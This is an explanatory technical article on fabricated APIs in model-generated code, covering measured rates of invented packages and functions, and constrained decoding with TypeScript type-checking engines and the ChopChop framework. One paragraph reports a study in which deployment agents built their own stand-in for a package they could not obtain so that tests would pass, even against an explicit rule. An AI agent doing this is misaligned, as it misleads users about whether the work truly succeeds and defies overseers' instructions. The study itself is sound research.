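# Grounding generated code in checkable facts: constrained decoding, project context and compiler checks

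## What is a fabricated API, and how often do models write one?

An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions, settings and addresses that other programs use to interact with a piece of software. A fabricated API is a function, parameter, web endpoint or package that generated code uses but that does not exist. Researchers have found fabricated APIs in code that language models wrote in Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Rust and Go. Many papers call the problem "hallucination", the general term for a model's false output.

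A fabricated API often takes less work to check than most false output. Whether a function exists is an environment fact, meaning a fact about the software surroundings that a program can look up, such as an installed version or a test result. Engineers use these lookups to block invalid output while the model is writing, to put facts into the prompt beforehand, or to check the finished code. The same approach may also work for coding agents, systems in which a model edits files and runs commands on its own and then reports what it did, because some of those reports concern facts that a computer has recorded.

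### What code refers to

A language model writes text one token at a time, and a token is often only part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called decoding uses those probabilities to choose the next one. Ordinary decoding does not check names against a list of existing functions. If a name resembles thousands of real names in the training data, its tokens can be highly probable even if the function does not exist.

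Three lines of Python show what there is to get wrong:

```python
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
print(sales.head(5))
```

The first line loads pandas, a widely used package for working with tables. The second calls a function, `read_csv`, and passes it a file name through a parameter, then stores the result in `sales`. Every value in a program has a type, such as whole number, text or table, which determines what the program may do with it. Here `sales` is a pandas table, so it has an attribute `head` that returns the first few rows, which a whole number lacks. Programmers call names like `sales` and `read_csv` symbols, and a symbol table records which names a program defines and what type each has.

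Developers install packages such as pandas from a package registry, a public index that anyone can add to (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). Python also comes with a standard library of modules (files of ready-made code), such as `os` and `math`, which need no installation. The word after `import` is the module's name, which can differ from the name of the package that supplies it. For example, `import yaml` loads a module from the package PyYAML. Standard-library imports and mismatched names have both led researchers to count correct code as invented.

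### Five kinds of fabrication

An invented package is the kind that researchers have counted most. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, prints a case from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. The task was to set up monitoring for a piece of software, and the answer began by loading two packages:

```javascript
const { NodeSDK } = require('@opentelemetry/auto');
const { getNodeAutoInstrumentations } =
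  require('@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node');
```

The second package is real and the first is not, which is hard to guess from the names. In the Go language, a package's name is a web address, and models tend to invent the last part of it. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined the output of a compressed model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count measures a model's size) and found that more than half of the addresses it gave on github.com, the main site for sharing code, were fictitious. For addresses on other sites, the model typically named a site that does host Go packages but got the path wrong. An invented package can also be a security risk, because an attacker may register its name and publish malicious code under it.

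Functions and attributes come next. A model might write

```python
sales.first_rows(5)
```

although pandas tables have no `first_rows`. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, describe a conversation in which ChatGPT called `getElement` on a type that lacked it. The developer reported the error, and the model apologised and proposed several fixes, which led to more missing names. After a few rounds it was back at a version of the original mistake, now spelled `getAnElement`. Constants and constructors (the functions that create a new object) belong here too. Tileria and Pârțachi (2026), in *Hallucination Inspector*, call all such inventions "phantom symbols" and look for them in code that moves an Android app from an old API to a new one.

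With an invented parameter the function is real but has no slot of that name:

```python
pd.read_csv("sales.csv", skip_empty=True)
```

The real parameter is `skip_blank_lines`. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which a model passed `punctuation_pattern` to `CountVectorizer`, a text-processing tool that has no such parameter.

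In a wrong-type error every name exists and the value is of a kind the function cannot take:

```python
sales.head("five")
```

Miranda-Pena and colleagues count this line as a hallucination because the code misrepresents an interface the library defines, even though nothing in it is made up in the ordinary sense. In their own, subtler example, a model passed a list of number pairs to a function that picks at random from a one-dimensional list.

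Finally, code can call a web service at an address, or endpoint, that the service does not offer:

```python
requests.get(SHOP + "/v2/sales/summary")
```

Here the relevant record is the service's published specification, since no symbol table on the developer's machine covers it.

### Errors that look similar

A syntax error, such as a missing closing bracket, breaks the grammar of the programming language. Tufano and colleagues found one in code from Google's Gemini, which had written `__global` where CUDA, a language for graphics processors, requires `__global__`. Miranda-Pena and colleagues compare syntax errors to grammatical mistakes in speech. Spotting a syntax error doesn't require knowing which libraries exist.

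A real call that does the wrong thing is more troublesome. If the task was to show the last five sales, `sales.head(5)` runs without an error but returns the first five. In one project that Tufano and colleagues examined, GitHub's Copilot assistant had called `selectRelevantChunks()` where the program needed `selectChunks()`, and both functions existed. In another, Copilot correctly updated a program to a newer version of a security library but made up the checksum, the string of characters that confirms a download is intact. A list of valid names would not have exposed this error, because Copilot had put an invented value in a legitimate place.

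Library changes blur the boundary further. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested models on updated APIs. Among programs that failed to adopt the update, 16.4% of failures came from using the old API and 12.3% from mixing old and new calls. When a model picked the new function, the most common update-related failure was a wrong parameter, at 26.6%. A call from last year's documentation may be valid on one machine and fabricated on another, so the fact to check is whether the name exists in the installed version.

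Coding agents have two other problems with confusingly similar names. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) uses "phantom" for a package that an agent lists as required but the code doesn't need, and "hidden" for one that the code needs but the agent forgot to list. Both kinds of package can be real. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents projects that depended on a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. In the main experiment, the agent knew the package's correct name, and it wrote its own stand-in to make the tests pass in all 16 runs without a rule against doing so and in 15 of 24 runs with one.

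### Counting invented packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic count in *We Have a Package for You!*. They gave programming tasks to 16 models, three commercial ones from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) and 13 open ones, which anyone can download. About half the tasks were questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and a language model wrote the rest from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

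An import line names a module rather than a package, so the researchers had to get package names in other ways. They collected installation commands, which appeared in 7% of outputs. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages it required, and separately asked which packages would help with the original task. Nearly all the names came from these two questions. For GPT-4 Turbo in Python, installation commands supplied 1,381 of 76,313 names. The study therefore mostly measures which packages models recommend when asked, and only to a small extent which ones they write into programs unprompted.

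The researchers then compared every name with the registries' lists as of 10 January 2024. Of 2.23 million recommended packages, 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from the lists. This share, called the package hallucination rate, averaged 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. Spracklen and colleagues present these as minimum figures because an attacker might already have registered some of the invented names, which would then pass as real.

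Models often invented the same package names repeatedly. When the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times, 43% of the names appeared every time, while 39% never reappeared. Restricting decoding to more probable tokens slightly raised the rate of invented packages, which suggests that models often rate the false names as likely. Few of the names were typing errors. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package name, and nearly half differed by six characters or more. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages suggested to someone who had asked for Python.

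The measured rate of fabricated packages depends on what the reference list includes. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that `os` and `math` appear in no registry, so comparing answers only with a registry marks these standard Python modules as fabricated. They asked eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages, and scored the Python and Ruby answers with and without the standard library on the list. In Python, under ordinary decoding, including the standard library lowered the rate from 32.3% to 24.7%. The largest difference was 9.4 percentage points, when the models reviewed and revised their own answers. In Ruby, the difference never exceeded 2.5 points.

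The problem remains after the correction, at least for small models. The eight models' corrected rates averaged 29.7% across the four languages, ranging from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for Qwen 1.5B. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 points lower.

There is some evidence against reducing the 2024 figures by a similar amount. Churilov repeated the Spracklen experiment on newer models, at first with the same package lists, and a later audit of the names marked as invented found no standard-library modules. The size of this error evidently depends on how a study extracts and filters names. The audit did find the PyYAML problem, where a correct import line uses a module name that differs from the package name. Correcting for this made the largest difference for every model. Combined with corrections for packages too new for the old lists and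 strings that no registry would accept as a name, it lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

### Newer models

Churilov's corrected study is the best available measurement of recent models. In April 2026, Churilov ran five models on the prompts from the 2024 study and collected 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries, using two lookup methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented only if every lookup found no package, or if someone had registered the package after the model wrote the name.

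Invented packages, as a percentage of all packages named:

| Model | Study | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 3.59 | 4.00 | 3.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Churilov | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Churilov | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Churilov | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Churilov | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 |
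| GPT-5.4-mini | Churilov | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 |

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models perform about as well as the best commercial models of 2024, although all five do worse than GPT-4 Turbo in Python and better in JavaScript. Neither comparison deserves much weight, because Churilov took names from import lines and installation commands in the generated code, whereas most of the 2024 names came from asking models for a list. The study is more reliable on how its own five models compare: all of them invent some package names, and the rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, falls within the range of the commercial models.

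Between 2.2% and 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented package. Across the five models, rates were about 5% for tasks written by a language model and 2% to 3% for real Stack Overflow questions. These figures may be too low or too high. The prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have entered the newer models' training data, which would lower the rates. GPT-5.4-mini ran at its minimal reasoning setting and the two Claude models ran without extended thinking, so users who turn these features up may see different rates.

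*WildCode Revisited* (2025) took its prompts from logged conversations between real users and chatbots, and found that newer models invented fewer packages than the older models in the original logs. It also found that the remaining invented names were one-offs, which fits poorly with Churilov's results, where all five models had 104 invented names in common.

### Functions, parameters and types

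There is less evidence on the other kinds of fabrication. Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran six models on three collections of Python tasks that require libraries, and their abstract reports that 8.1% to 40% of responses contained non-existent library features. In the detailed results, however, 8.1% is the share of GPT-4's errors on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, that involved a non-existent feature. The paper reports a share of all responses only for the three small models it tested, and that share ranges from 5.4% to 22.2%.

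For BigCodeBench, another of the task collections, one can estimate the missing numbers by multiplying the share of programs that failed to run by the share of those failures that involved an imaginary feature. For the small model Gemma2 2B, these shares were 49.4% and 44.9%, which gives 22.2%, the share of responses that the paper reports. The same calculation gives about 7.5% for GPT-4 (20.4% failures, 36.6% of them involving imaginary features) and about 6.3% for Claude 3. So a rate somewhat under one in ten looks plausible for the strong models of 2023 and 2024 on library-heavy tasks.

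Even that figure may be too high, because the study identifies imaginary features by the error message Python gives when a program crashes, and a crash can have other causes. The researchers checked 200 cases from each collection by hand. In two collections, they traced more than 30% of these cases to tasks that did not clearly state what the input or output should be. For example, if a model writes code for a table but the hidden test supplies a plain array, the code raises a type error, which the study counts as a hallucination.

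Tufano and colleagues searched GitHub for saved changes whose descriptions blamed an AI tool for a fault, searched shared ChatGPT conversations for apologies, and interviewed 20 people who code with AI. Missing functions or attributes accounted for 15 of 230 confirmed fixes, 47 of 453 confirmed mistakes in conversation, and 6 of 185 interview passages. Misuse of real functions, by choosing the wrong one or passing the wrong arguments, came up about as often. These figures are shares of the faults that people noticed, so they don't show how often models write missing names. They suggest that missing names are a common complaint but a minority of what goes wrong, and that developers catch many of them in conversation, before the code reaches a project.

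No public study gives a fabrication rate for the strongest models of late 2026, or for coding agents built on them. Churilov tested models from March 2026 or earlier, without tools. An agent can catch false names by searching a registry, reading a library's source or running its code, which a model answering in one pass cannot do.

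## How can a decoder refuse code that could never compile?

A registry search finds a false name after the model has written it. Constrained decoding checks each token before it joins the text, using a program called a constrainer to accept or reject it. For code, an obvious rule to enforce is that the program must compile, meaning that it passes the checks of the compiler, the tool that translates source code into a form a computer can run. But that rule applies to finished programs, and the constrainer has to check a program that the model is still writing.

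### Beginnings that can still be finished

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a constrainer for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which variables have types. Their running example is a function that tests whether a piece of text is a whole number. The model has got this far:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
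  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`text` is a string (a piece of text), and `Number(text)` converts it to a number, `num`. `parseInt` reads a whole number out of a string, and the compiler allows only a string as its first argument. The three lines contain no mistake yet, because the model can still complete the call as `parseInt(num.toString())`. If it closes the bracket right after `num`, nothing it writes afterwards can make the program compile.

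To state this exactly, let *L* be the set of all complete programs that compile. The prefix language of *L*, written *Lᵖ*, is the set of all texts that one could still extend into such a program:

*Lᵖ* = { *s* : there is a text *s′* such that *s* followed by *s′* is in *L* }

The extension may be empty, so every complete program is in *Lᵖ* too. The three lines above are in *Lᵖ*, but they would not be if a closing bracket were added. A completion engine is a program that determines whether a text is in *Lᵖ*.

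An ordinary compiler can't do this job, because it tests whether a text is in *L*. It reports a missing bracket in the three lines, as it does for almost any unfinished program, so a decoder that relied on it would refuse nearly every token. Ignoring bracket errors doesn't help much, because a compiler that treated `num` as the whole argument would still report a type error, even though adding `.toString()` would fix it. A completion engine has to separate the errors that more text can repair from those it can't, which compilers don't do. Rewriting a compiler to do this would be an enormous job. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) puts Rust's compiler-related code at more than 600,000 lines.

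One proposed workaround for Rust uses a small program that closes the open brackets in unfinished code and fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, so that the ordinary compiler can check it. The aim is for the compiler to report only errors that no continuation could fix. When it reports one, the system interrupts the model, returns the error message and lets the model revise what it has written. This makes it a repair loop that starts before the code is complete, rather than a decoder that refuses tokens. It also works with models available only as an online service, whereas constrained decoding needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which those services generally don't return.

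### One step of the decoder

Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num` and only six tokens have a real chance of coming next. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the verdicts follow the rules of Mündler and colleagues' constrainer.

| Next token | Model's probability | Verdict | Probability after refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | 0.46 | refused: the argument would end as a number | 0 |
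| `)` | 0.30 | refused: the argument would end as a number | 0 |
| `.toString` | 0.12 | accepted: can lead to a string | 0.75 |
| `.toFixed` | 0.04 | accepted: can lead to a string | 0.25 |
| `ber` | 0.04 | refused: no declared name starts with `number` | 0 |
| `;` | 0.04 | refused: the bracket is still open | 0 |

The probabilities of the accepted tokens add up to 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. Dividing each by 0.16 makes them add up to one, a step called renormalising, and the decoder then draws from the new probabilities. In general, if *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t* and *Z* is the sum of *p* over the accepted tokens, the decoder draws an accepted token with probability *p*(*t*)/*Z* and never draws a refused one. In a real case like this example, CodeLlama 34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, continued with `, 10)` without constraints and with `.toString()` when Mündler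 and colleagues applied them.

One way to carry out this step is masking, in which the decoder tests every token in the vocabulary, sets the probability of each invalid one to zero, and draws once from the rest. Vocabularies often contain more than 100,000 tokens (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*), so masking can require 100,000 tests for each token written. Simple grammars allow shortcuts that make this practical. Type rules are harder to shortcut, and when Mündler and colleagues tried masking with their engine, every task exceeded the five-minute limit.

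Their own decoder draws a token from the model's original probabilities before checking it, so the engine checks only that token. If the engine rejects it, the decoder removes it, renormalises and draws again. The model doesn't have to run again, since its probabilities for this position are already known. Both methods give the same result on average, and `.toString` stays three times as likely as `.toFixed` however many invalid tokens are drawn first.

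The number of checks depends on how likely the model is to draw a valid token. Lipkin and colleagues note that a decoder that didn't strike out refused tokens would need 1/*Z* draws on average, which is 6.25 in the example. Striking them out reduces this to five at most, because there are only four invalid tokens. Most steps need fewer checks than this one. When Mündler and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in their tests, the engine accepted the first token drawn in 99.4% of cases.

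### From valid tokens to a valid program

Checking one token at a time is enough to guarantee that the finished program compiles, as a short induction shows. At the start, the text is either empty or a function header from the prompt, and both are in *Lᵖ*. If the text so far is in *Lᵖ*, it remains there after the next token, because the decoder adds a token only if the longer text is also in *Lᵖ*. To stop, the model must produce an end token, which the constrainer accepts only if the text is in *L* itself. Anything the decoder returns after an end token therefore compiles.

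The decoder also can't get stuck partway through. If a text in *Lᵖ* is complete, the end token is available. Otherwise, the text has some valid continuation, and there is always a token for the first character of that continuation because vocabularies contain all the common single characters.

These guarantees depend on reaching the end token. Until then, the decoder guarantees only that the code can be completed validly, as the unfinished `parseInt(num` can, even though it does not compile. Experiments and products have to limit how long generation runs. Mündler and colleagues allowed 1,000 tokens and 300 seconds per task, and programs that hit either limit account for many of the compilation errors that remained under their constraints.

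Refusals can cause such overruns. In one of their cases, CodeLlama 34B started to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such method. The constrainer refused it, and the model generated `.toString` instead. It then kept appending legal calls, such as `slice`, `split`, `reverse` and `join`, to the same expression without ending the statement.

Sometimes the mistake comes earlier than the code a constrainer blocks. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a smaller CodeLlama model declares `divisors` as a constant and, several lines later, tries to lower its value. A constrainer can block the assignment, but it can't go back and change the declaration. The model can still finish the function validly, but not with the loop it had begun. *ChopChop* reports that models typically fail to recover from such conflicts and at best fill the remaining space with legal but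 useless text, such as comments.

These cases reflect a mathematical weakness of checking locally. Lipkin and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model can obey the rule as far as "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and then have no sensible way to continue.

Suppose a model begins 90% of its programs with A and 10% with B, and that only 1% of the programs starting with A are valid, while all of those starting with B are. If the model generated programs without constraints and a compiler rejected the invalid ones, about 92% of the remaining programs would start with B. A token-by-token decoder allows A because some valid programs start with it. As a result, 90% of its programs still start with A, and it has to force nearly all of those onto continuations to which the model assigns low probability.

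More generally, *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes that masking would match the model's own distribution over valid outputs only if the decoder also weighted each token by its chance of leading to a valid ending. Lipkin and colleagues approximate that weighting by generating several drafts in parallel. A very small *Z* suggests that a draft has run into trouble, so their method tends to drop such drafts and copy the more promising ones.

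*Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) argues that excluding ill-typed programs during decoding does not improve the model's understanding of types, and may worsen its choice among the well-typed programs that remain.

### Following types through unfinished code

The decoding algorithm works for any language that has a completion engine, so the hard part is building one. Engines for syntax are well established and usually use a context-free grammar, a list of rules for building larger pieces of code from smaller ones. One rule might define a call as a name, an opening bracket, an expression and a closing bracket. The grammar is "context-free" because each rule applies regardless of the surrounding code.

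The grammar therefore can't express typing. `parseInt(num)`, `parseInt(text)` and the misspelt `parseInt(txet)` all have the same form under its rules, and only the declarations on earlier lines determine which compiles. This is a serious gap because about 94% of the compilation errors that Mündler and colleagues saw in generated TypeScript were type errors, and only 6% were syntax errors.

Compilers fill the gap by attaching information to the pieces of a program as they analyse it. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) explains the technique with a miniature language that has whole numbers, decimals and strings. Types pass up from smaller pieces to larger ones. In `(5 + 2.3) + "oops"`, the inner sum is a decimal because it combines a whole number with a decimal, and adding a string to it is invalid in this language. The symbol table, which lists the names declared so far, passes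 down from the whole program to its parts, and also from each statement to the next. Each statement looks up the names it uses, adds any name it declares, and passes the table on. A grammar with such information attached is called an attribute grammar, an idea the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1968.

An ordinary attribute grammar assumes a finished program, so Mündler and colleagues handle unfinished ones with a prefix automaton. An automaton is a machine that reads text one character at a time, moving from state to state, and accepts the text if it finishes in one of certain accepting states. Many automata have dead ends, states from which no further text leads to acceptance, but a prefix automaton has none because its designers remove every step that would lead to one. The engine therefore only has to feed in the text and check whether the automaton is still in any state.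 It can be in several at once, since after `num` the name might be complete or the start of a longer one.

Each state of the automaton records the position in the syntax and the facts needed for typing. After `parseInt(num`, those facts are the names declared so far with their types, that the current expression is a number, and that the call requires a string. The automaton reads tokens one character at a time, so the same engine works with models that have different vocabularies.

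The full automaton is built from smaller ones, two of which deal directly with fabricated APIs. The one that reads variable and function names accepts only names in the current symbol table. The one that reads what follows a dot accepts only attributes of the type to the left of the dot, so the model can't write `num.sort` when `num` is a number, however probable those tokens are. Other automata enforce rules unrelated to names. For example, if a function declares that it returns a number, the model can't close the function until every execution path through it returns one.

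What remains is to decide whether `num`, a number, can still become a string. The engine first works out which types the unfinished expression could have if no further operation followed. When a program has declared a number `x` and a string `xy`, the text `x` could end up as either. From each of these types the engine then searches a graph in which the nodes are types and the links are operations: using an operator, taking an attribute after a dot, or calling a function. For the example, the successful path is

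number → (take `.toString`) → function returning a string → (call it with `()`) → string

Since the path arrives at the required type, the automaton keeps the step that begins with `.toString`.

The search needs a stopping rule because the graph is infinite. Every number has a method `valueOf` that returns the number, and because the method is itself a function with its own `valueOf`, the types can nest forever. Mündler and colleagues have the search skip any type that is more deeply nested than both the start and the goal, unless it contains a basic type that the search hasn't reached yet. On the way from number to string, the search skips "function returning a number" but follows "function returning a string". Any path it finds is valid, since every link corresponds to code that the model could write, but it can wrongly report that no path exists if the only path runs through a type it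 skipped.

The engine covers a core of TypeScript in about 11,000 lines of Python, whereas the official compiler has more than 427,000 lines. It leaves out:

- imports of libraries, apart from a single built-in one for cryptography
- classes, types and enumerations (fixed lists of named values) that the programmer defines
- functions used before the point where the program defines them
- generic functions, which work for many types, when the programmer defines them
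- `for…in` loops, and assignments that unpack several values at once
- inference of a function's return type, which the programmer has to write out

The lack of support for imports matters most for fabricated APIs, since many of the examples in the previous section involve packages and their functions. This constrainer can keep a model to the real attributes of numbers, strings and arrays, but it rejects all packages, real or invented. Other constrainers get a project's own names by querying its language server, the program that supplies an editor with completions and error messages.

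### Soundness and completeness

The wrong negatives and the missing features are both examples of incompleteness. A constrainer is sound if it accepts only programs that are valid in the target language, and complete if it accepts every valid program. It can be trivially sound by refusing everything, or trivially complete by accepting everything. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) describe the programs a sound constrainer accepts as a subset of the target language, and those a complete one accepts as a superset. A constrainer that enforces only TypeScript's grammar is complete but unsound, because it accepts `parseInt(num)`. Mündler and colleagues designed theirs to be sound, and gave up completeness to do so.

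The refusal of `ber` in the table above is an example of this drawback. TypeScript allows a program to call a function before defining it, so `parseInt(numberAsText(num))` compiles if a suitable `numberAsText` is defined later. Under the full language's rules, `ber` could therefore still have led to a valid program, and the constrainer was wrong to refuse it.

Biagiola and colleagues show that refusing valid code can lead a model to write a wrong program. In one task, Gemma 2 2B has to count the palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) in a range. Without constraints, it calls `isPalindrome` and defines that function at the bottom of the program, which is valid TypeScript. Mündler and colleagues' constrainer rejects the call because `isPalindrome` isn't in the symbol table yet. The model has already written `is`, and it completes the name as `isNaN`, a built-in test for values that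 aren't numbers. The finished program compiles but gives wrong answers. The constrainer would have refused 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that the same model wrote without constraints.

Better engineering could narrow this gap but not close it. A constrainer can be both sound and complete for a context-free grammar, but not for a rich type system. A compiler checks one finished program, while a completion engine has to determine whether any of the infinitely many continuations of a partial program is valid. For sufficiently expressive rules, that question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always finish and answer it correctly in every case. An engine that has to respond before the next token will therefore sometimes have to accept or refuse code without having settled the question. Refusing in those cases makes it incomplete, and accepting makes it unsound.

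Researchers disagree about whether a checker should risk rejecting valid code or accepting invalid code. Biagiola and colleagues would put soundness first, because a constrainer that accepts invalid code no longer guarantees anything. They would then reduce incompleteness, the rejection of valid code, by supporting more of the language or by training the model to stay within the supported part. For their compiler feedback, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues would rather miss an error than raise a false alarm, because a false alarm makes the model abandon valid code, while a later check will catch a missed error. The two groups differ because their systems can undo different things. A standard constrained decoder never revisits a token, so one wrong acceptance can leave the program unable to compile, whereas a system that lets the model rewrite earlier lines can be more lenient.

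### ChopChop, a general framework

Mündler and colleagues' engine enforces one property in one language. Because it works on program text, they had to handle details such as operator precedence as well as the typing rules. ChopChop, which Nagy and colleagues published at the programming-languages conference POPL in January 2026, is a framework for building constrainers of many kinds. It builds a constrainer from a grammar and one or more "pruners" that the user supplies. A pruner takes a set of programs and removes those that break a rule.

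Nagy and colleagues explain it with a toy task, which is to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has produced `1+2` and its two most probable next tokens are `+` and `2`. ChopChop proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the possible readings of the text. Either the number 2 is finished, or more digits will follow.
2. For each reading, it builds a description of every program that could result. These programs are syntax trees, which represent code as nested parts and leave out details of spelling.
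3. It applies the pruners. One removes every program that contains an even number, and the other removes every program with an odd total.
4. It checks whether anything is left. If nothing is, it discards the text.

After `1+2`, ChopChop refuses the token `+` because `1+2+` has no valid completion: the even number 2 can no longer change. It accepts the token `2` because `1+22` can still grow into `1+221`, which has two odd terms and an even total.

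The sets in step 2 are usually infinite, and ChopChop stores them as definitions that refer to themselves. For example, "a sum is a number, or a sum followed by a plus sign and a number" describes infinitely many sums. Pruners work directly on these definitions. When a pruner reaches a part it has already processed, it inserts a link back to the earlier result, which lets it finish in many cases. ChopChop doesn't guarantee that a pruner will finish, and a badly written one can run forever.

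Nagy and colleagues built two constrainers with the framework to show its range. One makes a model rewrite a formula without changing its meaning, by accepting only programs that a fixed set of algebraic rules can derive from the original. The other enforces types in a small subset of TypeScript, which was enough for 72 of the 809 tasks they considered from a standard collection of short programming problems.

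Because of how it handles function calls, the TypeScript pruner is complete but unsound for the subset it covers, the reverse of Mündler and colleagues' choice. While the model is still writing the part that names the function, many functions are possible, each with its own argument types, and there can be infinitely many valid combinations. The pruner therefore keeps all possible arguments until the function is known, then checks them against its type. Since models write from left to right, the function's name is normally finished before the first argument begins, so the pruner loses little precision in practice by waiting.

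ChopChop keeps the guarantee despite its unsound pruner by checking the finished program. When the model produces the end token, the decoder tests the complete program against the full rule, which is feasible because there is only one program to examine, and returns it only if it passes. Unsoundness therefore only wastes computation on dead ends. Nagy and colleagues prove that if the pruner is complete, any valid program that the model could have written without constraints remains at least as likely with them, under the common ways of sampling tokens. A constrainer that is complete for the whole language can't cause the `isPalindrome` problem, but ChopChop covers only a small subset of TypeScript, which excludes many valid programs before pruning starts.

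Maghera and colleagues argue that ChopChop suits types better than properties that depend on values. In C, for instance, `16 / num` is an error when `num` is zero, so a constrainer for safe division should allow it only where earlier code ensures that `num` is not zero. Self-referring definitions would need a separate symbol for each possible value of `num`, and the number of cases grows too large to manage. Their own framework, AGDecode, extends attribute grammars to unfinished programs. It translates the rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a general-purpose program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. With a perfect solver, the method would be sound and complete. Real solvers sometimes return "unknown", and AGDecode can then either refuse the token, which keeps it sound, or let the model continue and check again once there is more code.

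## Do programs improve when types are enforced during decoding?

Two research groups have run the same TypeScript constrainer on the same six open models. Mündler and colleagues, who built it, report that the models produced more correct programs with it, while Biagiola and colleagues report that the models produced fewer. Both results can be right because the groups applied the constrainer to different programs.

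The measure in dispute is functional correctness, the share of generated programs that pass their unit tests. These tests run a program on sample inputs and compare its answers with the expected ones. Researchers call the share pass@1 when the model gets one attempt at each task. A program that doesn't compile can't pass, but one that compiles may still compute the wrong thing. Removing compiler errors therefore improves functional correctness only if some of the programs that newly compile also pass their tests.

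### Constraining only the programs that failed

Mündler and colleagues tested six models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used collections of short programming problems. Each task describes a function in English and gives its first line, and the model writes the rest. Each model attempted the 159 HumanEval tasks four times with different random seeds, producing 636 programs, and the 384 MBPP tasks once. The models were Google's Gemma 2 in three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), DeepSeek Coder 33B, CodeLlama 34B and Qwen2.5 32B.

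Type constraints reduced the number of programs with compiler errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, averaged over the six models. Enforcing only the grammar would have reduced it by at most 9.0% and 4.9%, assuming that every program with a syntax error would otherwise have compiled.

These averages combine models with very different error rates. On HumanEval, the constraints reduced Gemma 2 2B's failures from 103 to 44 out of 636 programs (16.2% to 6.9%), and Gemma 2 27B's from 15 to 2 (2.4% to 0.3%). The larger model had the greater percentage reduction (86.7% against 57.3%), but the constraints fixed only 13 of its programs, compared with 59 for the smaller model, because it had few failures to begin with.

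The gain in correctness was much smaller. Pass@1 rose by an average of 3.5% in relative terms, or just under two percentage points. The gains ranged from 0.3 points, for Qwen2.5 32B on MBPP, to 3.4 points, for CodeLlama 34B on the same tasks. Many of the programs that compiled only with the constraints were evidently wrong in other ways, especially those from weak models. Across both collections, the constraints turned 26 of Gemma 2 27B's failures into programs that compile, and 17 of these passed their tests. For Gemma 2 2B, the published rates imply that only about 15 of 99 passed. The constraints also helped models translate programs from Python, and helped most when models repaired programs that had failed to compile.

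In some of the rescues, the constrainer's refusal led the model to a correct program. Asked to find the largest divisor of a number, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a correct loop that returns the first divisor it finds, but put nothing after the loop. TypeScript rejects this function because for some inputs it would finish without returning a number. The constrainer stopped the model from closing the function there, and the model added `return 1`, the right answer for the missing case. In a translation task, Gemma 2 2B copied the call `s.split()` from Python, where it needs no argument. TypeScript requires one, and under constraints the model wrote `s.split(' ')`.

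The constrainer covers only part of TypeScript, and Mündler and colleagues wanted to estimate what a version covering the whole language would do. In this experiment, each model therefore wrote a program without constraints first. The researchers kept the program if it compiled. Otherwise, the model generated it again under constraints, and they used the new version.

There is a good argument for this procedure. If a program compiles, every prefix of it can be extended to a valid program, so a complete constrainer would accept each of its tokens. Given the same random draws, the model would write the same program with or without such a constrainer, so the original can be kept as the constrained result.

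The procedure also can't lower pass@1, because it replaces only programs that have already failed. It gives the model a second attempt at those tasks, but the researchers did not compare this with a second unconstrained attempt, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

### Constraining every program

Biagiola and colleagues applied the constrainer from the first token of every program. They ran each setting ten times, at three temperatures (0.1, 0.5 and 1.0). Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. At low temperatures, the model nearly always picks the most probable one. They tested all six models on HumanEval, and also tested the weakest and strongest, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B, on MBPP.

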